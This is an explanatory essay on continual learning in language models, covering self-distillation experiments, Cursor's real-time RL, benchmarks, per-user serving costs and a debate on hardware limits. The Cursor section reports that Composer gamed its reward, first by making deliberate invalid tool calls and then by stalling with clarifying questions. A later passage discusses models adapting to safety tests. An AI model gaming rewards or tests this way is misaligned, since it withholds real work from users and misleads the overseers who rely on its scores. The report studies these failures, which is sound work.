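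Experimental evidence supports him. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, using Wikipedia articles totaling about 200,000 tokens. When the model trained to predict the text of the articles, it answered 9% of questions about them fully correctly. When it trained on questions and answers drawn from the articles, it got 80% right. The questions and answers came to about five times as much text, which may account for some of the difference. Still, gradient descent could evidently store the facts, and predicting the articles was a poor way to teach them.

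### Rewarding the outcome

With reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score for its work and doesn't have to memorise what happened. It also tends to keep more of its old abilities than when it learns by imitation.

The drawback is that one score contains very little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

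bits on average. That is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.47 bits when p is 10%. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Suppose a week of work runs to 5 million tokens and ends with a thumbs up from the user. The model learns at most one bit from this, with no indication of which of its thousands of actions deserved the credit. In ordinary training, developers make up for this by having the model try the same task many times, but nobody can run the same working week again.

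### Learning from a copy that has the context

By the end of the week, a model that still has everything in its context may be noticeably better at the job than a fresh copy. On-policy self-distillation trains the fresh copy to behave like the experienced one. The same network plays both parts. As the "teacher" it has the extra context, and as the "student" it doesn't. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, each training step works like this:

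1. The student sees only the task and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the task, the extra context and the student's answer. At each position in that answer, it computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token.
3. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a few per cent of the way towards the student's, so that the teacher improves too.

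The loss adds up the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities over all the tokens in the answer:

L = Σₜ KL( P(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

P stands for the student's probabilities and Q for the teacher's, which training treats as fixed during the step. The task is x, the extra context is c, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the student has written so far.

Suppose a company always writes the day before the month, and this entered the model's context on Monday. At a date in an email, the student assigns a 20% probability to starting with the day and 80% to starting with the month, while the teacher assigns 95% and 5%. The divergence at that token is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05), or about 1.9. The two mostly agree on the rest of the email, so the loss there is close to zero. The update therefore concentrates on what the week's context changed.

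Patel likes this objective because it needs no reward and gives feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. It can also keep forgetting low, because the student trains on its own answers. But a single round can only pass on what the model has learned in its context. If Byrnes is right that language models can't build up a large body of new concepts in context, the teacher won't have them to pass on. Repeated rounds might get further, since each would start from improved weights.

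### New skills gained and old ones kept

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on three skills, giving the teacher an expert's answer to each training question. They also measured the model's average score on six tests of older abilities, which was 65.5% before any training:

| New skill | Score before | After supervised fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older abilities, fine-tuned | Older abilities, self-distilled |
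|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Using software tools | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

In all three cases, models learned more from self-distillation than from ordinary fine-tuning and lost less of what they could already do. One model learned the three skills one after another and kept them all. Some losses don't show in the averages. After chemistry training with self-distillation, the score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, though ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 35.3%.

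On questions about the natural disasters, the self-distilled model scored 89%, close to the 91% the original model scored when given the right article. The self-distilled model also correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers.

These results are impressive, but for the disasters the teacher's context included the correct answer as well as the article. With the article alone, the final score was 75%. An ordinary week of work comes with few correct answers, so 75% is probably the better guide to what the method could do there. Self-distillation also took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. With a model of 3 billion weights, it did worse than fine-tuning, because the model was too poor at learning in context to be a useful teacher. Its advantage over fine-tuning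 was four points at 7 billion weights and seven points at 14 billion, which suggests that the method should suit today's much larger models.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) came closer to learning during use by taking a person's next message as the extra context. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. A teacher given the complaint assigns the extra words a lower probability, and training makes the student less likely to write them. If the user instead moves on to an unrelated arithmetic problem, the teacher's probabilities hardly change, so the student learns almost nothing from the message.

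With this method, a model with 4 billion weights learned to write for one simulated user who liked short, casual answers. Its answers beat the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in more than 95% after 200. A larger model learned three compatible preferences one after another, from 500 exchanges each, and kept the earlier ones.

This is a partial answer to Patel's claim that one user supplies too little data. The model could already write short, casual answers and only had to learn that this user wanted them. Putting a description of the user's tastes in the prompt worked about as well. A language model played the user and judged the answers, and real users are less consistent. A model surely needs more data when more of the lesson is new to it, and these experiments don't show that 50 exchanges could teach an unfamiliar skill.

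### When the student goes wrong early

The teacher has to comment on whatever the student wrote, including everything that follows a mistake. If the student makes an error in the third line of a 30-line proof, the remaining 27 lines build on that error, and the teacher would never have written them.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this prefix failure and explains why even a perfect teacher could not fully correct it. After the mistake, the teacher's probabilities are split between continuing the failed argument and breaking off with a word such as "Wait". The teacher may give "Wait" a high probability in line four, but the student's text is already written and continues the failed argument, so the teacher can only do the same again in line five. The training data never show what should come after "Wait", so the student may learn to interrupt itself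 but isn't taught how to repair the proof.

To fix this, they have the teacher rewrite the student's whole answer and then train the student on the rewritten version. They tried this with 23 difficult mathematics problems that a model with 8 billion weights had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, the model solved nine of them at least once, nearly twice as many as with the best standard method. Patel takes this as a sign that the problem is fixable. It may be in mathematics, but a model that teaches itself this way needs a reference solution to write the correction, and most jobs don't supply one.

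*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a simpler remedy. The longer a wrong answer has run, the less often the teacher can finish it correctly, so the method trains on all of a correct answer but only the early part of a wrong one. The method still requires knowing which answers were wrong. The failure is also easy to miss. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a model trained only on problems it had failed became less accurate on new problems while its training loss improved.

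A different failure affects "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five of them on mathematics with full solutions in the teacher's context. All five then scored lower on competition problems, by 0.8 to 6.4 points, with the largest drop from 37.2% to 30.8%. A teacher with the solution in its context doesn't need to reconsider its steps, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to reconsider less, although it still has to find the answer without seeing the solution.

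Kaur and colleagues tested this explanation by using a larger model to teach the same student. The student improved to 39.2% when the teacher did not have the solution in its context, but fell to 35.0% when it did. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, had raised a thinking model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers became only slightly shorter. Perhaps medical questions depend more on knowledge and less on trying out several approaches. A model that learns during deployment could have the same problem, because a teacher with access to the week's results may skip checks that a fresh copy still needs to make.

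Patel also has a more speculative idea for getting more out of scarce data, which he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of its work and practise in it, updating its weights as it did so. He points to EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of simulated games for every step it takes in a real one. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Sutton's objection that any simulator leaves out most of the world applies too.

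### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Companies already use some of these methods. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a targeted form of self-distillation that the company used to train its coding model. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the job, the final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder listing the available tools at the point where the model went wrong. The model with the reminder is the teacher, and the model without it is trained to match the teacher for that turn only.

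Cursor also trains its Composer model on how users respond to it after release. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and reinforcement learning then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant loss of ability. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. The short cycle also keeps the training on-policy, or nearly so, because the data come from the model being updated.

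In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. The gains are modest, but the comparison measured how real programmers reacted to the model's work, which few experiments on continual learning do.

Composer also found two ways to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the penalty for failing. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited anything, but Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and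 changed the reward.

Engineers could catch these problems because they had one model to watch. If every customer's copy learned separately, each could find its own loophole, and a company could hardly assign engineers to watch every copy.

Cursor's system updates the model often, but it still trains in batches on pooled data, and the weights stay fixed between releases. Jackson and colleagues say that the rewards are noisy and that progress requires large batches. If one programmer produces 200,000 tokens in a cycle of 2 billion, that's 0.01% of the data. When half the users want detailed comments in their code and half want none, the pooled gradient can't fit both preferences. The model gets better at what its users have in common, but no user's copy learns how a particular team works. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes a similar objection to adding successful sessions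 to the next model's training data.

Cursor says it is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. This would narrow the pool of training data. A small company might not produce enough data for large batches, and separate weights would cost more to run.

### Measuring gains over time

A company that did train on one team's work would need to know whether the model was really improving with experience. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a benchmark from July, tests a model on every stage of a sequence, both before training and after each stage. Besides backward transfer, it measures forward transfer:

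forward transfer = average of (score on a stage just before training on it − the original model's score on that stage)

The average covers every stage except the first. Suppose the original model scores 40 on the second stage and 50 on the third. Just before training on each stage, it scores 46 and 48. Its forward transfer is (6 − 2)/2, or +2, so its earlier training helped slightly on average.

The researchers applied eight methods to one model with 8 billion weights. Some changed the weights, while others only rewrote the prompt or a file of advice. When the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn, only a form of self-distillation ended with all three scores at or above their starting values. Automatic rewriting of the prompt raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to the next task.

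The ranking changed when the model had to keup with four monthly versions of Wikipedia. Self-distillation did poorly at learning the new facts, and its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. GRPO did better, gaining up to 6.2 points on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged ones. But it did badly at predicting whether a company's shares would rise after its annual report, a task where luck has a large effect on the reward.

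These results count less against self-distillation than they appear to, because the benchmark altered the method. It used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, without a worked example in its context. That teacher still outputs last month's facts, so it is not surprising that the student was slow to update them.

The benchmark also included chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. Giving a larger model a written file of advice raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. For procedures like these, notes can evidently provide some of the benefit of changing the weights.

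Two other benchmarks test stronger models. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures what a system gains from experience separately from what it could already do. Leaving past experience in the context worked better than using specialised memory systems. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on earlier ones. Across 17 combinations of leading models and agent software, feedback and a chance to revise raised the completion rate by a median of only 5.3 points. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Leading models still gain much less from feedback than one would expect of a good new employee.

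### Testing a model that keeps changing

A model that learns after release is also harder to keep safe. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that developers mostly test a model's safety and train it to behave well before release, assuming it will then stay the same. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. Test results would soon be out of date, and full testing and retraining cost too much to repeat that often. The model could even learn from frequent tests and adapt to them. Ordinary fine-tuning can already weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Chan suggests cheap monitors that run while the model is in use, and checks that its behaviour stays the same when irrelevant details change, but doubts that these would be enough. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*,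 by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes also letting a system learn from long simulated use before release, pausing regularly to test how its behaviour has changed. Cursor can still test each new version before anyone uses it, but there would be no time to do that for a model that updated itself during a conversation.

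## What it would cost in hardware for models to learn from each user

Cursor can afford to update its model every few hours because all its users share the updated model. Giving each user a separate set of weights would cost far more, mostly because of loading the weights from memory rather than the learning itself.

### One set of weights for 64 users

For every token, a chip does two operations with each weight it reads from memory, a multiplication and an addition. For the simplest case, a short text and a model that fits on one chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token as

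time = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

N is the number of weights, and p is the number of bytes per weight. B is the memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. C is the number of operations the chip can do per second, and b is the batch size, here the number of users it serves at once. The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed.

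A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each fills 140 GB. Blackwell Ultra, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2025, moves 8 TB a second, so one pass through the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds. The chip can do about 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic for one user takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the pass while data is loaded.

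If 64 users need their next token at the same moment, the chip can use each weight for all 64 as the weight arrives from memory. The arithmetic now takes 3.6 milliseconds, still much less than reading the weights takes, so the chip produces 64 tokens in the time it needed for one.

With 64 separate copies of the model, this saving disappears. Reading all the copies takes 1.12 seconds, and storing them takes about 9 TB. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 268 GB of usable memory for Blackwell Ultra, enough for one copy but not two, so the operator would probably give each user a whole chip. Each user would still get a token every 17.5 milliseconds, but the operator would need 64 chips instead of one.

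A newer chip changes the speed more than the cost. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB a second for its current chip, Rubin, down from the 22 it first announced, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). At 19.2 TB a second, Rubin reads the 140 GB in 7.3 milliseconds and 64 copies in 0.47 seconds. But its listed memory is 288 GB, the same as Blackwell Ultra's, so the copies would fill just as many chips.

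The penalty for a private copy can be larger than 64. Reading and arithmetic take equally long when

b = pC/(2B)

which is about 310 users for Blackwell Ultra and 210 for Rubin. Up to that point every extra user of a shared model is nearly free.

Erdil's prices allow a rough check in dollars. Llama 3 70B, a model of this size that Meta released in 2024, needs two of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, which he prices at $2 an hour each to rent. If memory reads were the only delay, a private copy would produce about 48 tokens a second at $23 per million. He reports that one company served the shared model at around 150 tokens a second for 90 cents per million. Running the private copy day and night would cost $35,000 a year, which is far too much for a chatbot subscription, though perhaps not for a firm that wants an AI worker to do a specialist's job.

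### What the simple sum leaves out

This calculation leaves out the key-value caches, which hold the keys and values computed from each user's text. After loading the weights, a Blackwell Ultra chip has about 128 GB left for the batch's caches. For Llama 3 70B, that is room for about 390,000 tokens, or 6,100 for each of 64 users. The chip has to read each user's cache separately, even when users share weights, and reading full caches would add 16 milliseconds to the time for every token, nearly doubling it.

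It also assumes that the model runs on one chip. Operators usually split a large model across several chips, which read different parts of the weights at once but must wait for one another's results. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B could reach at most 234 tokens a second on H100s, using 26 of them. By his formula, reading the weights takes only 1.6 of the 4.3 milliseconds per token, and communication takes the rest. He concludes that when operators serve models at scale, communication delays limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. Traffic between chips also grows with batch size, so operators who want fast responses often choose batches smaller than the break-even size.

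The largest omission is that many leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose each token uses one in 32 of the experts. A chip serving one user then reads about 3% of the expert weights per token. A shared batch of 64 users reads more, because different users need different experts. Erdil gives the expected share as

1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ

where s is 32 here and b is 64, if the tokens are spread evenly and independently over the experts. The result is 87%. The 64 private copies together read the equivalent of two full sets of experts, so sharing cuts these reads by a factor of only 2.3, not 64. That makes private copies look much better. But they still take up 64 times the memory, and with 2,048 users in the batch the saving on reads is back to 64.

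A private copy also doesn't have to occupy a chip all day. The link between Blackwell Ultra and its companion processor carries 450 GB a second in each direction, so a copy waiting in the processor's cheaper memory could reach the chip in about 0.3 seconds. The 64-fold penalty therefore applies only while a copy is in use. This helps with someone who asks a few questions a day, but hardly at all with an agent that works around the clock.

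### Keeping a year of work in the context

The operator could leave the weights alone and let each user's context grow. For an ordinary transformer, every token adds

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

to the cache. The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 70-billion-weight version 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, and its other dimensions imply a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, this accounts for the 320 KB per token mentioned earlier.

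The cache for a million tokens would need about 320 GB, more than one chip holds. (Llama 3 can't take a context that long, so this is only a worked example.) Reading that cache would take 40 milliseconds for every new token, more than twice as long as reading the weights. Past about 440,000 tokens, one user's cache takes more memory than a private copy of the model.

In an essay on long contexts, Epoch AI estimated how much work experience would fit in contexts of various lengths. The last two columns below apply Llama 3's 320 KB per token and Rubin's 288 GB:

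| Context | What it could hold | Cache | Chips to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | half an hour of computer use, as screenshots | 320 GB | 2 |
| 10 million | about six hours of computer use | 3.2 TB | 12 |
| 35 million | a year of reading and thinking, as text | 11 TB | about 40 |
| 10 billion | eight months of computer use | 3,200 TB | about 11,000 |

The screenshot figures assume two images a second, at 250 tokens each, and recording that never stops. The eight months therefore amount to almost 700 eight-hour days, or nearly three years in an ordinary job. The cache for one employee would still fill more than a quarter of the chip memory in the 100-megawatt data centre that NVIDIA describes, which has 40,000 Rubin chips. Recording two full images a second is wasteful, since most of a screen stays the same from one moment to the next.

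The estimate for text assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech. Epoch AI rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, which leaves out everything else the person sees. This rate is of the same order as the one implied by the earlier estimate of 8 million tokens for six months of an employee's reading and listening.

Developers have several ways to shrink the cache. Llama 3 uses 8 key-value heads for 64 attention heads, which cuts the cache to an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, shrinks it further with latent attention, storing one compressed list of 512 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for Llama 3 70B. Erdil explains that this raises the arithmetic for attention about fourfold. That is often a good trade, because chips are idle so much of the time while data loads.

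An operator can also store each number in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of accuracy. If both savings worked in full, a token would take 20 KB, and a year of text would fit on three chips instead of 40. The savings may not combine fully, but personal contexts of tens of millions of tokens no longer look absurd for valuable work, though they still do for a free chatbot.

Other methods store the full cache but read less of it. *HHR* (2026) uses short codes to find the stored tokens that matter for the next one, and its settings select only 1.5% of all stored tokens at the final step. For a million tokens, that would cut the main read from 320 GB to about 5 GB, plus whatever the search reads.

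Sharing caches between users saves memory too. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a system that looks for similar prompts from different people and reuses the stored results, and warns that this creates serious privacy and security risks. Sharing caches would also do little for continual learning, because the experience that matters most is specific to each user.

Filling a long context also takes a lot of arithmetic. By Erdil's formulas, reading a million tokens into Llama 3 70B would keep a Blackwell Ultra chip busy for about ten minutes at full speed, nearly all of it spent comparing tokens with earlier ones. The operator has to store the cache between sessions or repeat this computation. Epoch AI mentions that Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token context because of the cost.

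Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a cache that grows with experience can't scale, and that people learn by compressing their experience. The figures support him for data like video. He is less clearly right about text, because cache compression has already improved a lot. As a compromise, Epoch AI suggests that a model could use its idle time to rework recent experience into a denser context, perhaps a learned cache that holds more than a written summary could.

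### A small set of weights for each user

An adapter stores experience in far less space. Suppose W is one of the model's weight matrices, 8,192 by 8,192, and x is its input. The adapter adds a second path:

y = xW + xAB

A has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, where 16 is the adapter's rank. Training changes only A and B, which together have 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many as the 67 million in W.

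Rank-16 adapters on every large matrix in Llama 3 70B's layers come to about 207 million weights, or 0.41 GB. The cache for about 1,300 tokens, a few pages of text, takes the same amount of memory. When the adapter can learn something from a longer text, storing it there therefore takes less memory than keeping the text in the context.

Adapters also preserve most of the benefit of batching. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains how a server handles a batch in which every request uses a different adapter. The server calculates xW for all the requests together, then calculates xAB separately for each and adds the two results. In the example with 64 users, the chip would read 140 GB of shared weights and 26 GB of adapters. This would take 20.8 milliseconds, compared with 17.5 milliseconds for one shared model and 1.12 seconds for 64 copies.

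Real servers lose some of this advantage. In existing systems the adapters compete with the caches for memory, and a request has to wait if its adapter isn't on the chip and there is no room to load it. The loading time is easiest to hide while the model processes a prompt, because batches are smaller then than during generation, and the length of each prompt is known in advance, while the length of the answer is not.

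Mixing adapters of different sizes, or ranks, on the same chips also causes severe slowdowns, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). The paper's system places and moves adapters according to their rank and popularity, which gave up to twice the output and needed up to 50% fewer chips. Some of that gain may depend on a few adapters being very popular, as they were in the production data behind the design, and none would be if everyone had a personal adapter.

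Storing the adapters is manageable. The companion processor for Rubin can have 1.5 TB of memory, enough for about 3,600 adapters of this size, and each could reach the chip in about a millisecond. *LLMs in Cloud* describes businesses that run thousands of adapters on one base model, with software that compresses them or predicts which ones users will need next.

Adapters and long contexts do not combine well. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a review of 62 papers, notes that a cache computed under one adapter is generally invalid under another. If a company's staff each had an adapter, the server would have to process the same handbook separately for every one of them. If an adapter changed every night, its user's stored cache would be out of date by morning, and recomputing it for a million tokens would take another ten minutes. The operator could avoid the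 extra computation per token by merging the adapter into the base weights, but this would create a full private copy of the model, with all the hardware that requires.

### How much an adapter can learn

The rank limits what an adapter can do. A rank-16 adapter can change a matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions, however much training data there is.

For a single task this seems to be enough. Baseten (2025) trained adapters of various ranks to write clinical notes and compared them with full fine-tuning. At 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind, but those of rank 8 and above still did as well as full fine-tuning. At about 6,000 tokens each, the examples total about 180 million tokens, five times Epoch AI's figure for a year of text. But this test was easier for an adapter than a year in a job would be, because all the examples taught the same task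 and a job teaches many different things.

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* summarises similar results from John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines, who found that well-configured adapters can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Ordinary training takes about six operations per weight: two for the forward pass, two to carry the error signal back through the network, and two to calculate the gradient for the weight itself. Training an adapter skips the last two for nearly all the weights, which leaves four of the six.

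LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model in different ways even when they produce the same scores on the new task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, split the trained weight matrices into independent directions of different strengths and found very different structures after the two kinds of training. Adapters can also cause a lot of forgetting, as the experiment with 1,000 trivia facts showed. But the damage from a personal adapter affects only one user, and the operator can undo it by removing the adapter.

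Together these results suggest that an adapter can hold one company's formats, preferences and recurring tasks. None of them shows that it could hold years of expertise in which each new skill builds on earlier ones. A higher rank would give the adapter more capacity, and even at rank 256 it would take up only 6.6 GB. But 64 adapters that large would fill 424 GB, and reading them would take three times as long as reading the base model, which would remove much of the benefit of sharing it. Sparse memory layers can also keep each user's changes small if a server stores only the slots that changed.

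### Training every weight

Full training needs much more memory than running the model. With Adam, a common optimiser, each weight takes roughly 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that set the size of its next step. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is about 1.1 TB, not counting the activations the chips must keep for the backward pass. Training this model would take at least five Blackwell Ultra chips.

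But the training would not take long. It takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 100,000 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate for a day of text, would take 17 seconds of chip time at full speed. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, but even at a third of that speed the job would take less than a minute of chip time. Users could take turns on the same machines overnight.

Methods that get more out of each lesson take more compute. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and teaching trivia with 64 paraphrases of each fact multiplies the tokens by 64, which would lengthen a 17-second training run to 18 minutes. Reinforcement learning with hundreds of attempts per task would take even more. Nightly training for one person is still affordable in many cases. The expense comes from the 140 GB of new weights it produces, which the operator must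 store and then run for one user at a time.

Adapter training avoids this and also needs less memory. The frozen base model takes 140 GB, and the adapter, its gradients and its optimiser data take about 3.3 GB. Several users' adapters could train on one copy of the base model at once.

### Why pooled updates cost the least

For 64 simultaneous users of the 70-billion-weight model, the options compare like this on hardware that moves 8 TB a second:

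| Where the learning goes | Memory for all 64 users | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, updated with pooled data | 0.14 TB | 17.5 ms |
| A rank-16 adapter for each user | 0.17 TB | 20.8 ms |
| 100,000 tokens of context for each user | 2.2 TB | 0.27 s |
| A full copy of the weights for each user | 9 TB | 1.12 s |
| A million tokens of context for each user | 21 TB | 2.6 s |

The table leaves out the ordinary context that every user also needs, and its rows for long contexts assume Llama 3's uncompressed cache. Compressing the cache sixteenfold would bring a million tokens per user down to about 1.4 TB, well below what separate copies would need. Short written notes need very little memory, only a gigabyte or two for a few thousand tokens.

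Existing hardware therefore already allows a model to learn something different for each user, as long as what it learns fits in notes, an adapter or a moderate context. Changing all the weights separately for each person is expensive, and so is keeping a detailed visual record of someone's work in the context. Memory requirements can explain why companies don't offer everyone a private full-sized model, but not why they don't offer personal adapters, which cost little more to run than the shared model. Scarce data and the lack of a good training objective are more likely reasons for that.

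A batch consists of streams of text, so private weights are cheaper per token for customers who run many streams at once. A company with 640 employees, a tenth of them using the model at any moment, fills a batch of 64 by itself. One engineer running 64 agents at once also fills it. If the batch stays full, a full private copy of the weights costs these customers little more per token to run than a shared model. Learning separately for each company is therefore much more affordable than learning separately for each person.

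Pooled updates, such as Cursor's, are cheaper still because their cost hardly depends on the number of users. A million private copies of the 70-billion-weight model would take up 140,000 TB of storage, and a million rank-16 adapters about 410 TB. A pooled update replaces one 140 GB set of weights with another of the same size. The developer needs the 1.1 TB of training memory for one run instead of a run for each user, and every server can still batch requests from different users together. The training data come from running the model for users, which the developer has already paid for and which Patel estimates takes 30–50% of an AI company's computing.

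## Do hardware limits put general intelligence out of reach?

The cost of moving data makes private copies of a large model expensive. Tim Dettmers draws a much broader conclusion in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, arguing that physical limits rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that developers have only a year or two of scaling left.

### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers begins by claiming that computation is physical. A computer has to bring information together before it can combine it. With smaller transistors, combining information takes very few resources, but he writes that the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. For example, processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small memories on the chip. All caches use the same technology, but larger ones are slower because their data sit farther from the arithmetic units.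 He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10 quintillion operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

Dettmers then argues that the transformer is "close to physically optimal". Its feedforward layers process information that is already in one place, and attention brings in information from elsewhere. He considers these the simplest ways to do two things that any useful network must do, so he expects little from replacing them. He gives no calculation to support this. Even if he is right, the claim is only about how efficiently a network carries out each operation, not how many operations it needs to learn something. Patel estimates that language models need at least 50,000 times as much text as a person, which suggests a better learner could achieve far more on the same chips.

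Dettmers sees a similar limit in biology. He writes that a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons almost exactly, and that cooking let humans get enough energy from food for larger brains. But a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he thinks her gut could not take in enough nutrients if both were any bigger. He believes digital computers are approaching their own limit.

Dettmers's next premise is that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. He reasons that physical resources interfere with each other as they accumulate, and that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. His example is particle physics, where experiments now cost billions of dollars and mostly rule theories out.

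The premise fits what researchers know about pretraining. In the Chinchilla formula, part of a model's loss comes from having too few weights and too little data. Each halving of that part takes about 7.7 times as many weights and 12 times as many tokens, or roughly 90 times as much computation.

For years, better chips offset much of the cost of using more computation. Suppose each doubling of computation adds one point to a model's score, and chip performance per dollar doubles every two years. A developer with a fixed budget then gains a point every two years. If chips stop improving, the developer needs 1,024 times the budget to gain ten more points.

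Dettmers thinks chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features manufacturers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, special units for multiplying matrices, faster memory, hardware for copying data, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the size of each number lets a chip read twice as many weights a second, but his research on number formats suggests that shrinking numbers further would mean giving up something else. He expects gains from better arrangements of chips within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. He therefore sees "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" before further improvement becomes "physically infeasible".

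He also defines AGI strictly, as a system that can do everything people can do, including physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. He complains that people who predict AGI usually leave out both physical tasks and the resources a system would need. By his definition, a system that could do every office job would still not qualify. The definitions discussed earlier, based on human cognitive abilities or on useful work, do not all require a body.

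Dettmers expects robots to have a limited effect because real-world training data is so expensive to collect. Factories already have specialised machines, and he thinks many of the remaining tasks are not worth automating. For instance, nobody has a good robot for sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, but he thinks one would make little money. He also doesn't expect a very intelligent system to escape these limits by improving itself, since each improvement would still take more resources than the last.

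### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, answered within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. State-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's available arithmetic, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu also called current models a lagging indicator, because developers had trained them on older chips and had yet to make full use of clusters with more than 100,000 new ones.

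The figure for training leaves room for at most a fivefold gain. The figure for running models seems to leave more, but much of that unused capacity results from the problem Dettmers describes. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model, the chip used about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity with one user and about 20% with 64. Better software can make batches larger or reduce the data the chip has to read, but it can't simply switch on the idle units.

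Still, there is good evidence that better software can get much more out of existing hardware. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, improved the software for running a DeepSeek model on B200 chips, an earlier Blackwell model. Total output peaked at three times that of vLLM, a popular open-source program, on the same chips. With more than a hundred sessions at once, each user also got results twice as fast. However, the company was testing its own product, and large AI developers may already have something better than vLLM. Dettmers himself wrote that vLLM is inefficient for smaller deployments and that better software could fix this. He and Fu disagree mainly about what will happen once developers have removed such inefficiencies.

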